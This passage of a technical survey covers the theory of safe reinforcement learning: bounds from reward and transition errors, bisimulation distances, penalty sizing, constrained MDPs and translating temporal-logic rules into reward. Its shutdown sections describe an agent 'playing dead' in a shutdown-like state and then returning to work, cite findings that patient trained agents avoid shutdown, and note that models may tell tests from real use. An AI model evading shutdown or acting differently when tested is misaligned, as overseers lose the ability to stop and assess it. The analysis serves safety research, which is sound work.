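Results about particular training methods also depend on the largest error. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the loss that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error.

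Developers often limit the damage by penalising the model for drifting from the one they started with. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the weight λ of this penalty falls. This is because the best policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales. Suppose all answers deserve the same reward, but the reward model overrates a forbidden answer by 1, and the original model gives it with probability one in a million. At λ = 1, the probability rises to about three in a million. At λ = 0.1 it is 2.2%, and at λ = 0.05 it is 99.8%.

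An error can be too small to change the best policy and still affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad answer that the reward model scores above the policy's current average but below the best answer. Training can stall near the bad answer, because moving towards it raises the predicted reward for a while. Checking only the optimal policy would not reveal this problem.

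*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects estimation error to safety. It bounds the learner's total loss partly by the error in an estimated rate of harm, and this loss limits how much more harm the learned policy causes than the optimal one. As with the safety gap, the argument uses the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

The size of the raw error is an imperfect measure, because doubling all the courier's rewards changes the yard's reward by 10 without affecting the ranking of any two policies. Skalse, Motwani and Gleave (2023), in *STARC*, define distances that standardise two reward functions before comparing them. These distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without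 the lower bound, two rewards could be far apart even though confusing them would cause little loss.

A safety proof needs only the upper bound. But the loss is averaged over starting states, so a small distance gives only the weaker, start-state guarantee.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

A wrong transition probability can do more damage than a wrong reward, because it affects which states the agent reaches later. The standard result is the simulation lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two models agree except that, after any state and action, they place a share of up to θ of the probability on different next states. Then the values of any fixed policy in the two models differ by at most

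γθ/(1 − γ)².

If the environment model misplaces a share θ of the transition probability, the agent can end up in a state worth up to 1/(1 − γ) less. This can happen again at every later step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ). The bound on the loss is 9,900θ at γ = 0.99 and 999,000θ at γ = 0.999. For a reward error, the bound grows only tenfold over the same range.

The lemma overstates the danger when θ is large compared with 1 − γ. Its proof counts a newly misplaced share at every step, and after enough steps these shares add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead follow the part of the two state distributions that still overlaps. At least a fraction 1 − θ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − θ)^t remains after t steps. This gives a bound of

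1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − θ)).

| Misplaced share θ | Original bound, γ = 0.99 | Sharper bound, γ = 0.99 | Original bound, γ = 0.999 | Sharper bound, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 999% | 91% |

The percentages are shares of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). A simple example with two models attains the sharper bound. In one model, the agent stays in a state with reward 1 at every step. In the other, at each step it has probability θ of moving permanently to a state with zero reward, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − θ).

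As with rewards, the bound on the loss doubles for a policy that is optimal in the wrong model. Dividing the courier's rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, as the lemma requires, and makes Δ equal to 9. The doubled original bound then allows θ up to about 0.00045, and the sharper one about 0.00048. If the actual mistake is that a delivery sometimes ends the job, the best courier cuts through the yard only when more than one delivery in 11 does so. Even the sharper bound is nearly 200 times stricter than this error requires.

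A policy that loses almost no value can still be unsafe, because a small change in probabilities can be enough to violate a safety rule. If each delivery has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the courier through the yard, a courier who delivers forever will eventually break the rule. We can infer safety from a small loss of value only if the same actions are unsafe in both models.

### Comparing environments with different states

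The simulation lemma also assumes that the two models have the same states. A test environment and the real world rarely do. Researchers compare such environments with a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar states afterwards:

d(s, s′) = the largest value, over actions a, of c_R |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s′, a)| + c_T W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a)).

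The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments, and c_R and c_T are positive weights. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a program can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they converge. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to the closest state in the other.

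In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) use weights of 1 and γ and prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most d. If states and actions are suitably matched, a policy that is optimal in one environment loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states when used in the other.

This generality makes the bound weaker in simple cases. If two environments differ only by reward errors of up to η, the distance can reach η/(1 − γ), so the bound on the loss can reach 2η/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the bound from the direct argument.

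### When a similar environment preserves shutdown

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna use this distance to ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy that is ε-optimal in every state reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. Unlike an invariant, which forbids something from ever happening, this condition requires something to happen eventually.

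For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which gives a reward of 1 once, or wait, which gives no reward. At γ = 0.99, a policy that shuts down with probability p at each step loses 0.01(1 − p)/(0.01 + 0.99p). The loss is below 0.1 only if p is above 0.083, so the agent shuts down within about 12.1 steps on average. The environment is therefore (13, 0.1)-safe.

The main theorem of Gunter and colleagues says that for every (N, ε)-safe environment there is some δ > 0 such that a second environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it meets two conditions:

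- Its bisimulation distance from the first environment is less than δ.
- Its safe states are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them.

In the example, any policy within 0.05 of optimal in a close enough environment shuts down within 14 steps on average, so the chance that it is still running after 140 steps is at most 10%.

The proof first merges states that behave identically, which doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown. Because the environments are close, their values are close, so a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment corresponds to one within ε of optimal in the old one. Isolation then limits how far the transition probabilities can differ. The total of probability moved times distance is at most on the order of δ, so the probability moved farther than √δ is at most on the order of √δ. The expected time to shutdown changes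 continuously with these probabilities, so a small enough δ keeps the increase below one step.

The halved tolerance and the extra step are only convenient choices. A small enough δ brings the new guarantee as close to (N, ε) as one likes.

### Playing dead

The theorem fails without the isolation condition. Gunter and colleagues show this by adding a state that is almost identical to shutdown and redirecting to it every action that used to lead to shutdown. In the waiting example, an agent in this state can choose an action that gives a reward of one millionth per step and returns the agent to work with a probability of one in a million.

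At γ = 0.99, with weights c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, the new state is within about 0.0001 of true shutdown. Shrinking the reward and the chance of return brings the two environments arbitrarily close. Yet the agent never shuts down. It stays inactive for about a million steps on average, returns to work, then becomes inactive again. The return barely affects the distance because discounting makes anything so far in the future nearly worthless.

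No policy can reach true shutdown in this construction, but the guarantee would fail even if the agent could choose between shutting down and playing dead. Playing dead is worth only about 0.0002 more than shutting down, so a policy within 0.05 of optimal could do either, and an exactly optimal policy would play dead.

The isolation condition rules out states that resemble shutdown but let the agent return later. The designer would have to show that it holds in the deployment environment, which they probably understand less well than the old one. This may be the hardest part of the proof for software that could pause itself or leave a copy running elsewhere.

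### How much change does the theorem allow?

The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists, but Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. As a rough calculation, suppose the agent shuts down with probability 1/N at each step. Lowering that probability by x delays shutdown by less than one step on average only if x is below 1/(N(N + 1)), which is about one in a million for N = 1,000. Since the proof allows probabilities to change by about √δ, δ would have to be around 10⁻¹².

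Computing the distance also takes many operations. For two environments with 1,000 states each, the worst-case formula gives around 10¹⁶ operations per action, not counting the repetitions needed for accuracy. If every transition is deterministic, the figure is a million. The distance depends on the scale of the rewards, so two environments that differ only in that one gives rewards twice as large can appear far apart.

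Even when the theorem applies, the agent may resist shutdown for a while and do harm before accepting it. Gunter and colleagues suggest choosing the safe states to match the designer's requirements, for example by counting a shutdown as safe only if it happens within five minutes of deployment. The first environment also has to be safe, which is a demanding assumption for patient agents, those with a discount factor near 1. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, find that under simplifying assumptions such a discount factor makes trained agents likely to avoid shutdown in new situations.

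### Fixed policies such as language models

Gunter and colleagues have a separate result for a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, that requires neither rewards nor near-optimality. Each state combines the model's internal representation of its input with facts about the world that the model can't see. Safety is the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. If the policy's output changes at a limited rate as its input changes, small changes to the inputs and transition probabilities can lower this probability only gradually. The bound on the decrease depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible; λ is close to 1 when shutdown takes a long time. With one safe state and λ = 0.99, the probability falls by at most about 10,100 times the size of a small enough change, so a change of one millionth lowers it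 by at most about one percentage point. Developers could estimate the original probability by running the model many times in a test environment. But a more capable model may be better at telling tests from real use, which would make its internal representations of the two differ more and weaken the guarantee.

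## Can a penalty be made large enough that near-optimal policies are safe too?

If the safety gap Δ is too small, a designer can widen it by subtracting a penalty p from the reward when the agent breaks the rule. At γ = 0.8, delivering forever is worth only 5, so without a penalty the courier's best policy is to cut through the yard for the reward of 10. A penalty of 5 makes the two options equally good, and any larger penalty makes delivering forever the best policy.

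Engineers often choose such penalties by trial and error. They can use theory to work out how large a penalty must be to make the optimal policy safe, and how a larger one affects policies that are only close to optimal.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study deterministic systems in *Safe Value Functions*. They call the safe set the viability kernel. From any state outside it, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. They call a value function safe if all its optimal policies keep the rule and earn as much reward as any policy that keeps it.

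Their condition for this is that leaving the safe set is immediately worse than staying:

(highest reward for an unsafe action) + γ × (highest value outside the set) < (lowest reward for a safe action) + γ × (lowest value inside the set).

The values inside the set are those of the best rule-keeping policy. If the inequality holds, even the highest-value way of leaving the set has a lower value than the lowest-value way of staying in it, so no optimal policy leaves.

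A penalty lowers the values outside the set, where the agent can't avoid it. It doesn't affect a policy that keeps the rule. Once the condition holds, a larger penalty therefore changes neither the optimal policies nor their values inside the set, so in theory no penalty is too large.

Suppose that an agent outside the safe set fails within at most T steps. Massiani and colleagues show that the following penalty is sufficient:

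p > [ r_out (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_unsafe − r_safe)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here r_out is the highest reward outside the set, r_unsafe and r_safe are the two rewards in the condition above, and V_min is the lowest value inside the set. The first term is the most reward an agent can collect before it fails, once failure is unavoidable.

In this version the penalty comes one step after the courier cuts through. T and r_out are zero, so the formula gives (10 − 1)/0.8 − 5 = 6.25. Discounted by one step, that equals the 5 found above, so the formula is exact here. If the courier can also wait and earn no reward, r_safe drops to 0 and the formula gives 7.5, although 6.25 is still enough. The formula overestimates the penalty needed because it compares cutting through with waiting, and no optimal courier would wait.

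A designer with an exact model and a fixed reward doesn't need the formula. If safe policies are optimal at one penalty, they remain optimal at every larger one, so the designer can search for a large enough penalty by bisection. Each run of the standard check at a trial penalty halves the range, so twenty runs narrow a range of 1,000 to about 0.001.

### Why slow failures need huge penalties

The formula divides by γ^T because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives T steps later. Suppose the courier gets its reward of 10 for boarding a lorry that drives into the yard T steps later, and it can't get off before then. At γ = 0.8, boarding is worth 10 − 0.8^T p, so p has to be above 5/0.8^T, which is about 47 if the drive takes 10 steps and about 350,000 if it takes 50.

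For rewards between 0 and 1, and a safe set whose lowest value is 0, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives these penalties:

| Steps to failure T | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 | 68 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 177 | 420,000 |
| 500 | 15,000 | 8 × 10²³ |

A more patient agent usually needs a smaller penalty, but not always. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 units of time from the near edge. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. Suppose the fall takes 1 unit. If rewards lose 63% of their weight over 0.2 units of time, the robot barely looks ahead and needs a penalty of 59. If they lose that much over 2 units, a penalty of 4.3 is enough. For still more patient robots, the required penalty rises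 again, towards 6, because they give weight to the losses over the whole drive to the far end.

Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable. If the designer can detect when the agent leaves the safe set and applies the penalty at that point, T is zero and the factor 1/γ^T equals 1. This requires knowing at least part of the safe set.

The necessary penalty also depends on the other rewards. In a simplified satellite model at γ = 0.6, the satellite fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward is for holding the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. When the satellite gets a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it can collect that reward on its way to an unavoidable failure. When it instead gets negative rewards for moving fast and using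 its thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because these rewards give some safe states a lower value than states where failure is unavoidable. Designers can keep the necessary penalty low by giving positive rewards only inside the safe set and negative ones only outside it.

### Penalties from less information

Thomas and colleagues need only the range of rewards and the time to failure. In their version, an agent that breaks the rule stays where it is and pays C at every step from then on. An unsafe action then earns at most r_max for H steps and −C forever after, while a rule-keeping agent earns at least r_min forever. Comparing the two gives

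C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For the courier at γ = 0.8, with H = 1, C has to be above 1.25. A penalty of 1.25 at every step is equivalent to a single penalty of 6.25, so this agrees with the other formula. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to be above 0.106 per step.

Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 to train four simulated robots to run without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with its head. Their method earned at least as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. Raising C reduced violations during training but slowed the growth of reward. Their safety theorem assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome its learned models allow. The theorem doesn't cover the program they tested, which averages over the models because planning for the worst made it explore too little.

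Both formulas assume that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) also covers noisy environments in which the agent can only make failure less likely. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for which the optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the rewards for the task. It bounds this penalty using the environment's diameter, which describes how long a run can take, and its controllability, which describes how much the choice of policy affects the probability of failure.

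Suppose, for example, that rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, there is no discounting, and every policy finishes within 20 steps on average. Suppose also that any deterministic policy that isn't as safe as possible is at least one percentage point more likely to fail than the safest one. If the penalty for failing is p, taking the extra risk gains at most 20 in expected reward and adds at least 0.01p to the expected penalty, so any penalty above 2,000 outweighs the gain.

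Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. In practice, their agent estimates a penalty from the values it has learned. A later version, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), uses the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far.

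In the *ROSARL* experiments, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. It learned a short route when its moves were reliable and a longer one when noise made slipping more likely. The learned penalty grew as the probability of a slip rose from 0 to 0.5. *ROSARL* also compared its method with two that directly limit the expected cost of collisions, using Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Such methods often use a limit of 25 per episode, but even with the limit set to 0, they still hit hazards often. The agent with the learned penalty hit far fewer hazards but also earned less reward. When collisions didn't end the run, it remained safer than the others but struggled to earn reward.

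### What a larger penalty does for near-optimal policies

A just-sufficient penalty leaves almost no safety gap. At γ = 0.8 and p = 5.01, the courier loses only 0.01 by cutting through the yard immediately. Raising the penalty further widens the gap, and we can calculate how much this limits violations.

Let J(π) be the value of a policy without any penalty and d(π) its discounted violation. If the agent pays the penalty once, at the first violation, the policy's penalised value is J(π) − p·d(π). Suppose that some policy σ that never breaks the rule is optimal at penalty p₀. Since d(σ) = 0, every policy π satisfies

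J(π) − p₀ d(π) ≤ J(σ).

Now let π be ε-optimal at a larger penalty p. Its penalised value is at most ε below the best one, and therefore at most ε below that of σ:

J(π) − p d(π) ≥ J(σ) − ε.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (p − p₀) d(π) ≤ ε, or

d(π) ≤ ε/(p − p₀).

The policy may randomise or use memory, and it needs to be ε-optimal only from the start state. If even the safest policy carries some risk, the same steps bound how much d(π) can exceed the discounted violation of σ.

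For the courier, p₀ is 5 and p − p₀ equals the safety gap, so this is the earlier bound ε/Δ. The table shows what the courier can do while losing at most 0.05, one per cent of the best value. The last column gives the smallest number of deliveries after which it can cut through the yard with certainty.

| Penalty p | Net reward for cutting through | Discounted violation at most | Deliveries before a certain violation |
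|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5% | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 21 |
| 55 | −45 | 0.1% | 31 |
| 505 | −495 | 0.01% | 42 |
| 5,005 | −4,995 | 0.001% | 52 |

Multiplying p − p₀ by ten cuts the discounted violation by a factor of ten but delays the certain violation by only about ten deliveries. Under any finite penalty, some policies that are ε-optimal from the start still break the rule late, because the agent discounts the penalty too.

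As before, a deterministic policy that is ε-optimal in every state is safe if ε is below the safety gap. If a penalty of p₀ makes safe policies optimal from every safe state, and the actual penalty p arrives at most T steps after the unsafe action, the gap is at least γ^T(p − p₀). A courier who receives a penalty of 505 immediately after breaking the rule will still keep it if their policy is less than 500 short of optimal in every state. For the lorry with the 50-step drive, doubling the penalty from 350,000 to 700,000 widens the gap only from 0 to 5.

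Randomised policies can still take a small risk at every step. Even with a penalty of 505, a courier who cuts through with probability 0.00002 each time loses only 0.05.

Letting the penalty grow without end does not fully avoid these limits. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses growing penalties to train language models on the reasoning of other models, shows that if the optimal policy has a finite value under an infinite penalty, its violation probability is zero, because any chance of violation would make the value minus infinity. But every policy with some risk then has the same value, whether the risk is small or large. A language model that gives some probability to every possible output, including forbidden ones, can never reach a finite value, so a developer cannot use the result to measure how close the model is to safe.

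### Does the learner's error grow with the penalty?

The bound ε/(p − p₀) falls as p rises only if ε doesn't rise as fast. A solver with an exact model can ensure this with little extra computation. By Feinberg and He's formula, widening the range of rewards tenfold adds about ten sweeps at γ = 0.8.

For a learner that works from samples, raising the penalty can weaken the worst-case safety guarantee. The general guarantee of Chen and colleagues assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so for a fixed number of samples, the guaranteed ε grows in proportion to the range of rewards. Suppose the courier has enough samples for an ε of 0.05 when the range is 1. With a penalty of 10, the possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the discounted violation is at most 0.05/5 = 1%. With a penalty of 105, rewards run from −95 to 1, so the guaranteed ε grows to 4.8 and the bound on the discounted violation rises to 4.8/100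 = 4.8%. For even larger penalties, the bound approaches 5%.

The guarantee is too pessimistic for the courier, which needs only one visit to the yard to learn the exact penalty for cutting through. The difficulty arises when the learner has to estimate a small chance of violation. With a penalty of 10,000, overestimating the risk on a street by 0.001 lowers its apparent value by 10, twice the value of delivering forever. The courier may then avoid a good street, and an underestimate of the same size may lead it to use a street it should avoid.

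Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. Their theory also assumes that values inside and outside the safe set are independent. A neural network breaks this assumption, because lowering its estimate for a failure state can also lower its estimates for nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. If the agent gets a bonus for acting randomly, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves safety only up to a chosen tolerance.

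### Why penalties fail when some risk is acceptable

If a designer accepts a small risk in exchange for more reward, a penalty may be the wrong tool. Massiani and colleagues show this with a very small example. At γ = 0.1, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or step into a failure state for a reward of 1 and pay the penalty one step later. If it takes the risky action with probability θ, they give its discounted reward as 0.1θ and its discounted risk as 0.1θ too. With a risk limit of 0.01, the best policy uses θ = 0.1. (If the agent repeats the choice at every step for as long as it stays, the exact figure is about 0.091, and the argument is unchanged.)

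With a penalty p, the agent's value is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

No penalty p makes the intended policy, θ = 0.1, the only optimal one. The best policy always takes the risky action if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ has a value of zero, so the intended policy is optimal, but so are the policy that always fails and the policy that never takes the risk.

The tie occurs because a policy that mixes two actions can be optimal in an ordinary MDP only if both actions have the same value, and then every other mixture is optimal too. A standard result called strong duality guarantees that some penalty makes the intended policy optimal, but not that a learner will return that policy. Slightly raising the penalty doesn't help either, because at p = 10.1 the best policy avoids the risk, but a policy that always fails loses only 0.001.

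Randomness in the environment causes a related problem. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if its lowest possible failure probability reaches some limit, and they look for a penalty that makes every action below the limit better than every action above it. But if the limit is 10%, actions with risks of 9.9% and 10.1% have almost the same expected penalty, so differences in other rewards can easily outweigh the difference in penalty. Their formula divides by qγ^H minus the limit, where q is the guaranteed probability of failing within H steps. They note that q can't exceed the limit, which makes this difference negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive penalty then meets their condition. The approach could work only if there were a clear gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions.

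### Limiting violations directly

A constrained MDP separates safety from reward. The designer assigns a cost to each state and action, then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. If the cost is 1 the first time the agent enters a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted cost of an episode is the probability that it contains a violation. In the example above, the constraint rules out every θ above the limit, and the optimal policy uses the highest θ that remains.

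The constraint must hold in the true environment, which a learner knows only approximately. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, study episodes of H steps with N constraints, where rewards and costs are between 0 and 1. Their learner samples every action in every state equally often and estimates the transition probabilities. The estimated model might have no policy that meets the constraints, even if the true one does. The learner therefore uses linear programming to find the best combination of model and policy among all models consistent with the data.

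The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's reward is at most ε below the best achievable under the constraints, and each cost is at most ε above its limit. For small enough ε, with S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is

(256/ε²) · S²AH³ · ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ).

For a two-state courier with two actions, 20-step episodes, one constraint, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18 billion samples, far more than such a simple task can require. Increasing the number of constraints from one to 100 raises the sample count by only about a third. The number of states matters more, because the proof has to control the estimation error for all policies at once. In an ordinary MDP, the equation for V* makes this unnecessary.

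With an ε of 0.1, the violation probability may be up to ten percentage points above the limit. A designer who wants at most 1% could set the limit to 0.5% and ε to 0.005, but this would sacrifice some reward and require 400 times as many samples. For a strict invariant, the limit is already 0 and can't be lowered to offset ε, so the guarantee allows a violation probability of up to ε.

This guarantee covers the policy at the end of training, and the learner may break the rule many times before then. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how to respect the constraint during learning as well. Their first algorithm starts with a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and runs it until there is enough data to consider others. It then deliberately overestimates each policy's cost and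 allows only those that are still within the limit. From these it chooses the policy with the highest reward, which it also overestimates to encourage trying actions it knows little about.

With high probability, every policy this algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. The total reward it gives up compared with the best allowed policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. The main term in this loss is inversely proportional to the margin between the limit and the known policy's cost, so halving the margin roughly doubles the loss.

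Liu and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for a designer who knows that a strictly safe policy exists but doesn't have one. Their second algorithm adjusts a penalty after each episode and adds a safety margin that shrinks over time. It keeps the total excess cost below a constant however many episodes it runs, whereas earlier algorithms allowed the excess to grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Episodes with a low expected cost offset those with a high expected cost in this total, so some early episodes can still be quite dangerous.

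"Zero violation" in the first result means that no policy exceeds the permitted expected cost. If the limit is a 1% chance of entering the yard per episode, the courier can enter it in about 100 of 10,000 episodes and still have "zero violation". The theorem also can't cover a strict invariant, because the limit would be 0 and no policy can have an expected cost below that.

Massiani and colleagues point out that, for a strict invariant, the constrained problem is an ordinary MDP restricted to the safe set, with the unsafe actions removed. Every policy in that MDP keeps the rule, however far it is from optimal, but to build the MDP the designer has to know which actions are unsafe.

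## When a safety rule is translated into reward, do near-optimal policies nearly obey it?

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't list the unsafe actions or calculate a sufficient penalty, but does know the rule. Many researchers therefore write the rule in a formal logic and have a program turn it into a reward for an ordinary learner to maximise. They hope that a policy with almost the highest reward will also obey the rule with almost the highest possible probability. With discounted reward, this fails even in very small examples.

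### Temporal logic and automata

The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs. A formula combines statements about the current state, such as "the courier is in the yard", with "not", "and", "or" and operators for time. G p means that p always holds, F p that p eventually holds, X p that p holds at the next step, and p U q that p holds until q does. The courier's invariant is G ¬yard, where ¬ means "not". GF depot means that the courier visits the depot infinitely often.

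A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so the natural score for a policy is its satisfaction probability. For an invariant, this is one minus the violation probability. A policy is ε-optimal for the formula if its satisfaction probability from the start state is at most ε below the highest achievable.

The translation usually goes as follows.

1. A program converts the formula into an automaton that reads the events of a run.
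2. The program combines the automaton with the environment, as it would a reward machine.
3. The agent receives reward when the automaton is in an accepting state.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning maximises the reward.

The automaton has to accept or reject infinite runs. A Büchi automaton, a common choice, accepts a run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For the courier, it needs an accepting state, "clean", and a second state, "broken", which it never leaves. For some formulas, such as FG p, which says that p eventually holds forever, the automaton has to guess when the permanent stretch has begun. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) turn each guess into an extra agent action that changes only the automaton's state.

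### No discounted reward is right in every environment

Alur and colleagues allow a translation to depend on the states, actions, labels and rule, but not on the transition probabilities, because a learner doesn't know them. The translation preserves optimality if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the rule, whatever the probabilities are. They prove that no reward machine with discounted reward, even one with unlimited memory, achieves this for reachability rules such as "eventually reach the goal". They add that the proof adapts easily to safety rules.

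A courier's choice between two districts shows why. On the way to the river district, the courier has a 10% chance of going through the yard, but after that trip the courier is safe forever. In the hill district, each step leads into the yard with probability δ.

If δ is zero, the hill district is the only right choice, so the reward has to give it a strictly higher value. Discounted value changes continuously with δ, so the hill district still has the higher value when δ is slightly above zero. But a courier who works there is then certain to enter the yard eventually, so the right choice is the river district, with its 10% risk. Therefore, no single discounted reward gives the right answer in both cases.

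Suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 − γ for each step before the first violation. A policy's value is then one minus its discounted violation. At γ = 0.99, the river district has a value of 0.9, and the hill district has a higher value whenever δ is below about 0.0011. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers this limit to about 0.000011. For every γ below 1, the wrong district has the higher value over some range of δ.

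### What a robust translation would need

Alur and colleagues also consider translations that change the environment. These may add states or end a run at random, as long as the new environment can be simulated using only a simulator of the original. In a step-wise translation, each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the original.

For example, such a translation can use a single discount factor in place of ones that vary between states. If the largest factor is 0.999 and some state has a factor of 0.99, the new problem ends the run in that state with probability 0.9% and scales up the reward there to compensate.

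A translation is robust if, for every environment and every ε above zero, there is some ε′ above zero such that all ε′-optimal policies for the reward are ε-optimal for the rule. The value of ε′ may depend on the environment. Optimality for both the reward and the rule is measured from the start state.

For the usual translations, in which the agent takes the same actions in both problems, the delayed courier shows that discounted reward can't be robust. However small ε′ is, a long enough delay makes the courier ε′-optimal for the reward while it satisfies the rule with probability zero, even when every optimal policy keeps the rule with certainty.

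Alur and colleagues prove more generally that no step-wise translation from safety rules to discounted reward is robust, whatever states it adds. This is because safety rules themselves are extremely sensitive to small changes in the environment.

### From probability 1 to probability 1 − δ

An example adapted from work by Littman and colleagues in 2017 shows this sensitivity. In a courier version, the courier stands on a doorstep beside the yard and has two actions. Staying put keeps it on the doorstep and jumping the fence lands it in the yard, each with probability 1. The best policy is to stay forever, which satisfies the rule with certainty.

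Suppose both probabilities drop to 1 − δ. A courier that always stays put then slips into the yard with probability δ at each step, so it is certain to break the rule eventually. A courier that jumps clears the yard with probability δ and is then safe forever. Jumping immediately is therefore the only optimal policy, and it satisfies the rule with probability δ. In the original environment, the same policy is certain to break the rule.

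This happens for every δ above zero, so a model that is wrong by one part in a billion can have an optimal policy that is as bad as possible in the real environment.

Discounted reward has no such discontinuity, because of the simulation lemma. With δ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 − γ per safe step, staying put is worth about 0.91 and jumping about 0.001. Staying put is arguably the better choice for a courier with a short job, since it takes 1,000 steps on average to slip. But the rule concerns an unlimited run, for which staying put is the wrong choice.

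The impossibility proof uses this difference. Suppose a robust step-wise translation exists.

- The translation doesn't see the transition probabilities, so it treats the two environments identically, and the translated environments also differ by at most δ.
- For small enough δ, a policy that is optimal in the second translated environment is ε′-optimal in the first.
- Robustness then makes the corresponding original policy ε-optimal for the rule in the first environment.
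- A robust translation also preserves optimality, so the same policy is optimal for the rule in the second environment.

No policy can be both, because the second environment requires jumping and the first forbids it. The proof also covers translations that take any bounded number of original steps per new step. Alur and colleagues left the unbounded case open but noted that such a translation might be very slow to simulate.

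### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A learner that worked with the rule directly, instead of translating it into reward, would still face the same sensitivity. Alur and colleagues prove that no learner has a PAC guarantee for safety rules if the bound depends only on the size of the problem, the accuracy and the permitted chance of failure.

Suppose the courier must choose either the left or the right street to work on permanently. One street is completely safe. The other leads into the yard with probability δ at each step, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A policy that chooses the left street with probability x has a satisfaction probability of x if the left street is safe and 1 − x if the right street is safe. For any ε below one half, it can't be ε-optimal in both cases.

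Suppose a learner were guaranteed, with 90% probability, to output at most a million policies that aren't ε-optimal. Then, with that probability, most of its first 2,000,001 policies would be ε-optimal. If δ is 5 × 10⁻⁸, there is at least a 90% chance that two million trial steps never lead into the yard. So in each case, the learner would have at least an 80% chance of never entering the yard and still mostly choosing the street that is safe in that case. But a learner that never enters the yard behaves identically in both cases, and most of its policies can't favour both streets. The two probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 1, yet they would total at least 1.6, so the guarantee is impossible.

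Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, independently proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if its outcome is always settled after some fixed number of steps, whatever happens later. "Stay out of the yard for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "always stay out" and "eventually reach the depot" are not. No PAC learner exists for a non-finitary formula, even if the learner can sample any action in any state.

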